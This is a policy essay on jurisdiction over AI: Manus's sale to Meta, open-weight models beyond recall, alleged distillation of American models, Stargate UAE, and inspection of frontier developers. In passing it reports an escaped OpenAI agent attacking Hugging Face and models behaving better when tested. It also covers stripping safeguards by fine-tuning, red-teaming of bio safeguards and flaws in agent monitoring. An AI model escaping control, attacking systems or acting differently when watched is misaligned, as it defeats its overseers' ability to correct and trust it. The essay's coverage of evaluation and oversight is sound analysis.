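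The evidence about the deal itself is stronger, because the NDRC published its decision. On 27 April it prohibited foreign investment in Manus and told the parties to withdraw from the acquisition. *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026) called the decision a "one-line statement". The order gave no reasons and, as *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (OPB, 2026) pointed out, did not name Meta. Zhou thinks the order was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign purchase of an AI company under the current rules, which date from 2021.

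Manus's owner was in Singapore, so it is not obvious that this was a foreign investment in China. The law firm O'Melveny notes that the order referred to the Manus "project" rather than a particular company, perhaps to show that officials were looking past the legal structure. Zhou believes they judged the business by its substance. Manus had developed much of its technology in China, with a Chinese team and data connected to China, and officials probably saw the move to Singapore as an attempt to avoid their rules.

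Undoing the purchase took about four months. *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reported that Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus by June. In August, Manus announced that it would delete data that some users had generated since the acquisition. People close to the company told reporters that three earlier shareholders, Tencent, ZhenFund and Sequoia China, had bought Manus back for $2 billion (Caixin, *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus*, 2026). Manus became independent again on 1 September, with its founders in charge (Caixin, *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵*, 2026).

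Meta seems to have recovered roughly what it paid for Manus, but it lost a fast-growing business. Manus's annualised revenue had reportedly risen from $100 million at the time of the purchase to about $500 million by June. Meta had paid around 20 times annual revenue, which by June would have valued Manus at $10 billion. In October Manus's parent company raised more than $500 million from Tencent and other investors, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). The parent company was also considering a joint venture incorporated in China, which could lead to a share listing in Hong Kong.

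### Why moving did not free Manus

Chinese officials questioned the founders in Beijing, where China could legally detain them, so it did not have to seize anything in Singapore. This is consistent with the *Lotus* judgment, because China enforced its law only on its own territory.

Singapore did not resist China's blocking of the Meta-Manus deal. Its national development minister, Chee Hong Tat, said in July that China had broken no local laws, and that the home country's government decides whether a technology company may leave for Singapore (China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026)). Singapore has good reasons to take this view, since it is a small country that wants business from both China and the United States.

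Meta was in many ways out of China's direct reach, since China blocks Facebook and Instagram. But companies in China spent about $18 billion on advertising with Meta in 2024, 11% of Meta's revenue. If Meta had refused to give up the $2 billion start-up, it would have put that income at risk and owned a company whose chief executive and chief scientist could not come to work.

The founders might have saved the deal by staying in Singapore when the NDRC summoned them. They would have had to avoid China indefinitely, and officials could still have pressured their relatives, former colleagues and Chinese shareholders. A founder with fewer ties to China would have less to lose. If Chinese engineers started a company in Singapore and did all their work there, the NDRC would also have a weaker legal argument than it had over Manus.

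China stopped Manus's sale to Meta but apparently not its move to Singapore, so regulators seem to have cared more about who owned the company than where it had its office. In mid-August the Financial Times reported that officials planned to lift the travel ban, and that Xiao had told staff to expect a return to Singapore soon. Now Finance's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令* reported that regulators had also told Manus its operations would not suffer once it had separated from Meta.

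### How a model gets away from its developer

Foreign governments have much less power over Chinese developers. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, for example, have few staff or assets in Europe or the United States compared with what they have at home. They also publish the weights of many of their models.

When a customer uses ModelCo's model, the request goes to a server that ModelCo owns or rents. A government can cut off the customer by ordering ModelCo or the server's owner to stop the service. Suppose instead that Moonshot posts a model on Hugging Face, with a licence that lets anyone use and change it. A company in Brazil downloads the file and loads it onto its own chips. The company can then use the model without contacting Moonshot, which may not know that this copy exists. If Moonshot goes bankrupt, or a government orders it to withdraw the model, the Brazilian company can keep using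 its copy and give it to others.

Running a copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training it. A model with a trillion parameters needs about a terabyte of memory. Eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, which fit in a single server, have about 1.1 terabytes, and a second server adds plenty of memory for long documents. A small group of criminals or spies would need only one or two such servers, though a company with thousands of customers would need many more chips.

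### Bans, blacklists and chip controls

An app ban works well against some problems. In January 2025 Italy's privacy regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek had told the regulator that it did not operate in Italy and European law did not apply to it, an argument much like Clearview's. A government can get around this defence by giving orders to Apple and Google, which control the app stores and have plenty of property in Europe.

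Microsoft and Perplexity, two American companies, were offering DeepSeek's R1 model from their own servers within two weeks of its release. Italians who used those services were not sending their questions to DeepSeek. Italy's ban on DeepSeek therefore made sense as a way to keep personal data out of China, but a similar ban would do little about a model that was dangerous in itself.

Denying a developer chips can slow down its next model but cannot affect the models it has already published, because each copy runs on the chips of whoever downloaded it. To stop people from using those models, a government would have to deny chips to everyone who might download them, including companies in friendly countries.

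The same problem limits controls on renting chips abroad. For Chinese companies, the American rule of November 2026 starts at 12 million TPP of computing power. Sixteen H200s come to about 250,000 TPP, or 2% of that limit. The rule could make it harder for Moonshot to train a large model in Malaysia, but a Chinese company could still rent enough chips there to run an existing one. Chips rented by a Brazilian company would not count towards the limit.

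Blacklisting makes it harder for a developer to buy technology. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department blacklisted Z.AI, then called Zhipu, so suppliers need a licence to send it American technology. Z.AI kept publishing models and sold shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange a year later. Financial sanctions would be harsher, since they could stop banks and customers from dealing with the company, although downloading its free models involves no payment to block.

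### Regulating whoever runs the copy

A government has more power over companies on its own territory that run Chinese models than over the developers in China. If a French cloud company offers Kimi to hospitals, France can inspect its servers, make the company test the model and fine it if something goes wrong. France does not need help from Moonshot or the Chinese government to do this.

However, the French company may know very little about how Moonshot trained the model. It can test for dangerous abilities and filter the model's answers, but it cannot say what was in the training data or whether someone hid a harmful behaviour there. It may also be unable to fix a serious flaw without damaging the model's other abilities. A law that requires information about training still depends on the developer, even if the company running the model is easy to find.

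Cloud companies advertise their services, but many other users will be hard to find, such as a criminal with two rented servers. Anyone with a copy of the model can also remove its safeguards with a little more training, usually at a tiny fraction of the original training cost. A government could order Hugging Face to take down the original file, but people who had already downloaded it could post it elsewhere.

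Beijing can refuse to register a model for use at home, or perhaps use its export controls to stop a developer from publishing it. But once a model is published, neither Beijing nor Washington can recall copies held in other countries, such as Brazil.

Measures against developers still matter, because copies go out of date. A company that relies on Kimi will fall behind if Moonshot runs out of chips or money and stops publishing better versions. Chinese developers could also decide not to publish their best models. Foreign customers would then depend on the developers' own servers, which would make app bans and orders to cloud companies much more effective.

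### The dispute over copying American models

In September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by distillation, using the models' answers to train their own. The NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies say the companies collected billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok in millions of exchanges, starting by late 2024.

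American developers restrict access from China, so the companies allegedly went through middlemen called "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. If one route stopped working, their software switched to another. Moonshot allegedly used answers from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's programming tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

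Distillation on this scale can be cheap. Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens for Claude Sonnet 4, so a billion tokens cost $15,000. The buyer still has to choose good questions and discard bad answers, but the price alone would not deter a company that can afford to train a frontier model.

Some details of the accusation cannot be right as written. The agencies say that DeepSeek used several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Two of the models they list, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not come out until August and September 2025, and DeepSeek had first released R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models and got the dates wrong. These errors do not refute the broader accusation.

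The agencies also say the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, which is a weaker claim than saying it ordered or paid for them.

In July, two months before the accusation, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). The American agencies also call it "legitimate and useful" in research. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, so the disagreement is mostly about whether the companies had permission, how they got access and how much they took. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use restrict customers' use of their models to build competing ones.

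It is also hard to tell how much the Chinese companies gained from distillation. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both sides have an interest in their answer, but DeepSeek's large staff of experienced researchers suggests that copying is not the whole explanation.

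OpenAI or Anthropic could sue for breach of contract, but they would first have to prove who was behind the accounts. They might then win an American judgment against a company with little property in the United States, and Chinese courts might refuse to enforce it.

The agencies instead recommend technical defences. They want American developers to look for suspicious accounts, share what they find with each other and subtly worsen the answers they give to suspected copiers. Worsening answers could harm honest customers, because those wrongly suspected of copying wouldn't know why their answers were worse.

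## Who controls an American company's data centre abroad

Stargate UAE is a 1-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi where OpenAI and the American software company Oracle plan to run AI models on Nvidia's chips. It is the first part of a 5-gigawatt campus announced in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described the campus as the largest of its kind outside the United States. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has authority over the land and everyone on it, while the US government has authority over OpenAI, Oracle and the supply of chips.

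G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). OpenAI's main local partner is therefore very close to the government that could send in the police. In return for American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centres in the United States.

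Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* on 8 December that the first two buildings are complete. Their 200 megawatts of capacity is 4% of the total planned for the campus. Completion doesn't show how many chips are installed and working, but if the buildings were full and provided as much computing power per megawatt as OpenAI's equipment did in 2025, they would have about 180,000 H100-equivalents. This is more than twice the computing power of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, but about 15% of that of Colossus 2.

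### Orders from Abu Dhabi and Washington

| Government | Orders it could give | How it could enforce them |
|---|---|---|
| UAE, as host | Hand over data; serve some users first; close the site | Searches, arrests of local staff, cutting off the power |
| United States, as OpenAI's and Oracle's home country | Hand over customers' data; stop serving a customer or country | Fines, seizure of American assets, arrests of executives |
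| United States, as the country that controls the chips | Keep Chinese users out; report on how the chips are used | Refusing more chips; prosecuting illegal transfers |

American investigators can get data from a site like this without asking the UAE. The CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in 2018, requires cloud and communications companies under American jurisdiction to obey a valid warrant for any customer data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. Microsoft had refused to hand over emails from a server in Dublin, and the Act settled that dispute against the company. If OpenAI can open an Emirati customer's conversations from San Francisco, it must hand them over when given such a warrant.

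G42 could reduce this risk by storing the conversations itself and keeping the encryption keys. OpenAI could then truthfully tell an American court that it had no access to the conversations. But questions must be decrypted before the model can answer them, so this works only if OpenAI keeps no copy of the questions or answers.

### The conditions on the chips

The US government at first approved chip exports to the UAE only for American companies. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* reported in October 2025 that Oracle was among them, while G42 was still waiting for approval. The following month, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips each, according to *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025).

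Commerce said both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but few details are public because export licences are confidential. An earlier licence for a partnership between Microsoft and G42 gives some idea of the requirements. It barred people from China and other countries under an American arms embargo from using the chips or entering the building, according to GIXtools' *US approves export of AI chips to UAE amid Microsoft-G42 partnership*.

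G42's system for meeting the conditions is called the Regulated Technology Environment. The company also plans to build monitoring, location checks and cryptographic tracking into its data centres, according to The Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*. One way to check a chip's location is to send it a message that only that chip can sign, then time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of less than 10 milliseconds means the chip is less than 1,000 kilometres away.

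A location check can show that nobody has moved a chip from Abu Dhabi to Shenzhen. American officials also need reliable records of who is using the chip, because the check can't detect whether a Chinese company is renting it in Abu Dhabi.

The Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS, is responsible for checking compliance. Much of its evidence would come from equipment that G42 itself installs and runs, and American officials would need the UAE's consent to inspect the site. The State Department promised the UAE continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance", in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

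In July 2026 the US government went further and dropped the licence requirement for the UAE government and a list of approved companies that includes G42, Amazon, Apple and xAI (Freifeld, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, 2026). The Commerce Department cited the UAE's help in the war against Iran as one of its reasons. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) stresses that this was not a general removal of controls. A company that isn't on the list may still need a licence.

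The same rule moved the UAE into a more trusted group of countries. This soon mattered, because in November BIS restored licence requirements for advanced chips going to several groups, including one the UAE had just left. However, Morrison Foerster explains that the new limit on serving Chinese companies applies worldwide and covers changes in how a data centre uses its chips after delivery. G42 would therefore probably need a licence to start renting a Chinese company more computing power than the limit allows, even though it had received the chips without one.

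### When the orders conflict

Suppose an American court orders OpenAI to hand over an Emirati ministry's conversations, and an Emirati court forbids it. The CLOUD Act lets a company object if obeying would break the law of a country that has a data-sharing agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia do. The UAE has no such agreement, but OpenAI could still ask the American judge to weigh the two countries' interests. Judges in these disputes often order the company to produce the data anyway.

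OpenAI would probably obey the American court, because most of its staff, money and computing power are in the United States. Its employees in Abu Dhabi would then risk arrest. G42 would probably obey the Emirati court, though it might lose access to American chips as a result.

If Washington issued an order against OpenAI like its June 2026 order against Anthropic, OpenAI could switch off its models in Abu Dhabi from California, and the UAE could not make it turn them back on. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that the full 1-gigawatt site will be able to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. A shutdown would do more harm as more of them came to depend on the site.

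### What the UAE could gain by seizing the site

In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described an "obsolescing bargain" between foreign companies and host governments. A mining company can demand good terms before it invests, because the government wants the mine. Once the company has dug the mine, it can't move it, so the government can raise taxes or seize the mine.

The UAE would have less to gain from seizing an AI data centre. OpenAI could delete the encryption keys for any model weights stored there, so the UAE would get the hardware without the models. Emirati engineers could still run models whose weights anyone can download, such as Moonshot's Kimi or the UAE's own Falcon. Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips have no remote kill switch, and the software already installed would keep working without updates.

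A lack of spare parts would weaken the site only slowly. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100s over 54 days, faulty chips and chip memory interrupted the work 220 times. If every such fault destroyed a chip, about 9% of the chips would fail in a year, and three-quarters would still work after three years without spares. Russia took a similar risk in 2022, when it kept more than 400 aircraft owned by foreign leasing companies. It has flown many of them since, partly by taking parts from other planes.

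But if the UAE seized the first 200 megawatts, it would lose much more than spare parts. It needs American chips for the other 96% of its campus, and the chips it has now will be outdated within a few years. The US government could also freeze Emirati property in the United States, where the Commerce Department values the UAE's investments at over $1 trillion. By comparison, the first 200 megawatts are worth about $6 billion at the project's average cost. Seizing them would make sense for the UAE only if its relations with Washington had already collapsed.

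### Data embassies

Some countries have agreed to protect foreign data much as they protect an embassy. In 2017 Luxembourg agreed to host copies of Estonia's most important government records, so that Estonia could keep functioning if someone attacked or occupied it. Estonia controls the servers, and Luxembourg's police may not enter the part of the data centre that holds them without Estonia's permission. Monaco later made a similar arrangement.

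The Gulf states have tried to extend the idea to business. Bahrain passed a law in 2018 that lets data stored in its data centres by foreign customers stay under the law of the customers' own country. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in 2025 with three versions of this status. In the strongest, a foreign government would have a data centre to itself under a treaty. In the other two, companies would run data centres for customers and apply a foreign country's law to some or all of the data.

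The announcements about Stargate UAE don't mention data embassy status, which would protect OpenAI's customers only from the host government. If France kept records in an Abu Dhabi data embassy that Oracle operated, the UAE would have promised not to search it, but an American court could still order Oracle to hand over any records the company could access. Estonia avoids this problem by running its own servers. A data embassy that used American chips would also remain subject to American export controls.

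### The war with Iran

Iran has no legal authority over data centres in the Gulf, but it has shown that it can stop them working. In March 2026, soon after the war began, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. According to The Straits Times, Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

In April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target, with a map of where it was supposedly being built. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war. The American forces there may help protect the campus, but they also make the area a target.

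Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the UAE has been revising its plans. The first 1-gigawatt phase would continue with more protection, while the rest would probably be spread across the country. Officials were considering underground buildings, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data. They were also adding air defences and electronic jamming. G42 said work was progressing as planned. Reuters could not establish how the changes would affect the cost or the timetable.

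Smaller sites would make it harder for an enemy to destroy the whole project at once, but they would need more guards, more power lines and fast connections between the sites. Serving customers from several sites is routine, but training one very large model across them is harder because the chips have to exchange so much data.

The Gulf states have kept their plans despite the war. Humain told the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026) that it was on schedule to build more than 6 gigawatts in Saudi Arabia. But investors now have to consider the risk of missile attacks, which ordinary property insurance usually excludes, so a Nordic site looks more attractive.

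### Trump's threat to tax data centres abroad

President Biden's January 2025 rule, which put some model weights on the control list, also tried to keep most computing power in the United States. To get general permission to export chips, an American cloud company would have had to keep at least half of its AI compute there and no more than 7% in any one country outside a group of 18 close allies, which did not include the UAE. If ModelCo were a cloud company with a million H100-equivalents, it could have had only 70,000 of them in Abu Dhabi. The Trump administration never enforced these limits and repealed them in November 2026.

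Trump threatened his "tremendous tax" on data centres abroad on 20 November, one day after that repeal took effect. He told reporters, "China will take all of them", according to Daly and Cooper (2026), in *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*. He also said his administration would not allow a planned data centre in Finland, Mollman (2026) reported in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*.

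Trump didn't name the company, but Google had announced in September that it would invest €13 billion in Finland. He had complained about the plan on 14 September. ServerNews' *Дональд Трамп «не рад» плану Google развивать ИИ в Финляндии* (2026) reports that he blamed Google's decision on the difficulty of getting American permits and urged the company to reconsider.

Trump admitted that he had not yet told his officials about his planned tax on US companies that build data centres abroad. He did not say how high it would be or whether it would cover existing sites. *Trump announces plan to tax US companies that build data centers abroad* (Deutscher, 2026) points out that an AI data centre would be hard to define, because cloud companies run AI chips and ordinary servers in the same buildings.

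The president can't create a tax alone because the Constitution gives that power to Congress, and Trump did not say whether he would ask Congress for a law (Bragg, 2026, *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*). In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law, IEEPA, does not let a president impose tariffs, so that law would be a weak basis for a tax on data centres in Finland. From January 2027, a bill would have to pass a Congress that Democrats control.

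Export law would be an easier way to get the same result. American companies can generally ship advanced chips to Finland without a licence, but BIS could start requiring one, as it did for Brazil and Malaysia in November. That rule exempted American companies, so a rule for Finland would have to include them. Such a rule would also be hard to justify on Trump's grounds, because Chinese companies rent chips in Malaysia, but there is much less sign of China taking over Google's data centres in Finland.

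*Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad* (Stan, 2026) reports that none of the White House's releases on the day of the announcement set out a policy. No order or bill to create the tax had appeared by early December.

Finland's leaders had played down Trump's complaint in September, two months before he threatened the tax. Prime Minister Petteri Orpo was "not very worried" (Suopanki, 2026, *Pääministeri Orpo ei usko Googlen vetäytyvän Suomen-investoinneista Trumpin vuoksi*). President Alexander Stubb said the investment would be good for relations between Finland and the United States (Kaleva, 2026, *Googlen Suomen-investoinnit ovat hyväksi Suomen ja USA:n suhteelle, sanoo Stubb AFP:lle*).

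Cloud companies would find it hard to bring all their computing home because they need sites near their customers for speed and reliability, and some countries require companies to process certain data locally. In October, Amazon announced an €18 billion investment in Germany, part of it for data centres. The threat of a tax may still make companies delay new projects, even if Congress never passes it. The threat also conflicts with the government's policy in the Gulf, where it dropped licence requirements in July partly to help American companies sell more chips.

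### Data centres in orbit

A data centre in space has no host country. Solar panels in some orbits get almost constant sunlight, and there are no local residents to object. But operators have to launch all their equipment, get rid of heat without air or water, and manage without repair crews.

The projects that have reached orbit are tiny. In May 2025 China launched 12 satellites for a planned computing network of 2,800. Together the 12 could perform about 5 quadrillion operations a second, which a handful of H100 chips could match. In November 2025 the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with a single H100 and used it to run a small language model. Google plans to launch two test satellites by early 2027.

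In January 2026 SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American satellites' use of radio, for permission to launch up to a million data centre satellites. SpaceX needs American approval for its rockets and radio links, so moving computing to orbit would not free it from American regulators.

Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the country that registers a space object "shall retain jurisdiction and control" over it. Each country is also responsible for its companies' activities in space and must supervise them. If SpaceX trained a model on American-registered satellites, American law would apply to the satellites wherever they were above the Earth. A country below could refuse to license a ground station on its territory, but it could not send police to search the satellites or cut off their power.

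A company might look for a country with fewer rules in which to register its satellites. Under a 1975 convention, only a launching state can register a satellite, meaning a country that launches it, arranges the launch, or provides the territory or facility for the launch. ModelCo could set up a company in Luxembourg, launch from New Zealand and try to register its satellites in either country. But it would first have to ship the satellites to New Zealand, and the US government could require an export licence for the chips inside.

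## Who can inspect a developer

A government that wants to regulate a frontier developer can ask for documents about what the company is doing, but the company writes them itself, so officials may want to check them. This could mean examining how a model behaves, its weights and training records, how staff use models inside the company, and the data centre where the chips are. An inspector in London can test a model's behaviour over the internet, but counting ModelCo's chips would require a visit to its data centre in Tennessee.

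### What an inspector can learn from a distance

An inspector can test a model's behaviour by giving it questions and tasks and studying what it does. Anyone with an account can do some of this, but the most useful tests need the developer's help. The developer can share an early version, switch off the safeguards so that testers can see what the model is capable of, or show testers its raw reasoning. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions since GPT-4.

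Testing a nearly finished model can miss dangers that arise earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the escaped OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

Inspectors can learn more from the weights and training records. Researchers with the weights can study what happens inside a model while it answers, and the records show what the developer rewarded it for during training. A developer could send all this to an inspector, but each extra copy makes the weights easier to steal, and the US government could require an export licence to send them abroad. It is usually safer for the inspector to work on the developer's own machines. Inspectors can already study the weights that some Chinese developers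 publish, though the training records are still in China. The US government published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025 and did not need DeepSeek's permission to test them.

An inspector can also question staff by video and read internal documents, though one who works this way mostly sees what the company sends. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in 2025 using internal material, written answers and interviews with key employees.

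Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that evaluators working on site at a developer understand more of the context and can investigate unexpected findings more easily. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about.

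Even on site, evaluators cannot investigate fully if the company restricts what they can use. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident, but they could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

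An evaluator based in San Francisco can't check from there how many chips a data centre has or how well its guards protect them. Anthropic rents much of its compute, so an inspector may need permission from both Anthropic and the company it rents from.

### The three government inspectors

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, has no power of its own to make developers submit models for testing. It tests models under voluntary agreements, though a developer that refused would risk an export order like the one against Claude Fable 5.

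The British government set up its AI Security Institute in 2023 without a statute. It promised in 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models, but had introduced no bill by the end of 2025. The institute's access therefore depended on developers' consent, and probably still does. It had more than 100 technical staff in 2025, making it one of the largest teams of its kind.

The EU's AI Office has the strongest formal powers of the three. Christoph points out that these powers extend to a model's source code. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access, but it cannot forcibly enter an office in San Francisco.

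The AI Office's main weakness is its size, because a legal right to see source code is of little use without enough people who can understand it. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit evaluating advanced models had 36 people when its powers began. The research group Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommends that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

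### METR's six people at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise. Both companies' plans follow the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team has six people, and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). However, the company can require them to redact some sensitive findings, and they work in its offices with its equipment and internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

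In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic used its right to redact and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

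This explanation is plausible, since a competitor would learn a lot from a detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its research. But readers can't check most of the evidence, so they have to trust METR's judgement. METR at least had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected important findings. It published a table of the main evidence it could and could not discuss.

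### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. METR will examine bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will publish some of what it learns.

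Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published the terms of its review of OpenAI in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff get six weeks from early December to review how OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment and will publish a list of the requests OpenAI accepted and refused.

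Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish results about such models. Its full findings, including those on internal models, go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

OpenAI can ask all four assessors to remove confidential information and to delay publication. Apollo faces another limit, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse too often.

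Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce's description of its own access as "not comparable" to an employee's supports this argument.

| Inspector | Can it compel access? | Access in practice | Who decides what the public sees? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US testing centre | No, but the Commerce Department can threaten export controls | Tests of advanced models, for up to 30 days before release | US officials, who must protect trade secrets |
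| UK AI Security Institute | Not by the end of 2025 | Tests of models and safeguards by agreement | Depends on its agreement with each developer |
| EU AI Office | Yes, with fines for refusal | Formal requests for information since August 2026; 36 people in the evaluation unit | The Commission, which must protect trade secrets |
| METR at Anthropic | No | Six people with employee-like access | METR, after Anthropic's redactions |
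| OpenAI's four assessors | No | Selected models, records and staff; six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo | Mostly the assessors, after OpenAI's redactions and any delay |

### Access that a company can take back

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it isn't, because METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't revoke, and too few people for the job. Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks a financial auditor with similar ties would probably have to step aside.

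In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), campaign groups asked Congress to make independent audits mandatory. They wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

Expelling METR would embarrass Anthropic, especially now that it has public shareholders, so a sudden end to the arrangement seems unlikely. A company could more easily reduce access gradually, by refusing a request or making more redactions. OpenAI's agreements already provide less than Altman promised two months earlier. Rules that let evaluators disclose such restrictions discourage companies from imposing them, but don't prevent it.

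American nuclear power stations have a stronger version of the same arrangement. Federal rules require their operators to give resident government inspectors office space and the same access as regular employees. An operator can't remove the inspectors because it dislikes a report. Nuclear inspectors can also take a serious problem to a regulator with power over the plant, whereas Transluce can formally take a disagreement no further than OpenAI's board committee. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators of AI companies take the most serious problems to a government body when other measures fail to resolve them.

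### What the SAFE AI Act would permit

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, bringing federal law closer to the nuclear model. Two Democrats and a Republican in the House published an outline of the bill on 19 November. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would be in charge of evaluations, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

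The bill would also require safety frameworks and incident reports, set civil penalties for violations, and create emergency authority to stop a model that poses "a serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). ModelCo could then no longer dismiss an evaluator for asking difficult questions. How much an evaluator could do would depend on whether they had the right to do things such as enter rented data centres, question staff alone and copy records.

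The bill's sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text, and most of its measures would start only 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in mid-2027, those measures would start around the end of 2028. Illinois will require yearly outside audits from 2028, though each developer will choose its own auditor.

Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's AI task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Unlike government evaluators, auditors hired by a developer have a reason to keep their client happy.

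### Does Britain's institute make a difference?

Britain has little compute and no large frontier developer of its own. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London but belongs to an American company. Britain is therefore a fairly good test of whether a country can influence frontier AI through expertise alone.

Several leading developers agreed in November 2023 to let governments test their models before release, but Politico reported the following April that most had not yet let the institute do so. Companies later cooperated more. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had worked with the American and British institutes and given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model.

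The clearest evidence of influence comes from 2025, when Britain's AI Security Institute tried to bypass the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping people make biological weapons. OpenAI gave the institute versions of the models without the usual safeguards to help with this work. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI changed its systems in response to some of them. The changes protected users everywhere, although Britain had not passed a law requiring them or threatened a fine.

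The institute also publishes Inspect, a free software tool for testing models, which METR and other evaluators have adopted. A government without data centres can therefore affect how other countries test AI.

Developers have good reason to cooperate because they get free work from people with rare skills, some of whom can draw on secret information about terrorists or hostile states. But their cooperation gives Britain influence only over problems that they also want to fix. If the institute concluded that ModelCo should delay a profitable model, ModelCo could still release it.

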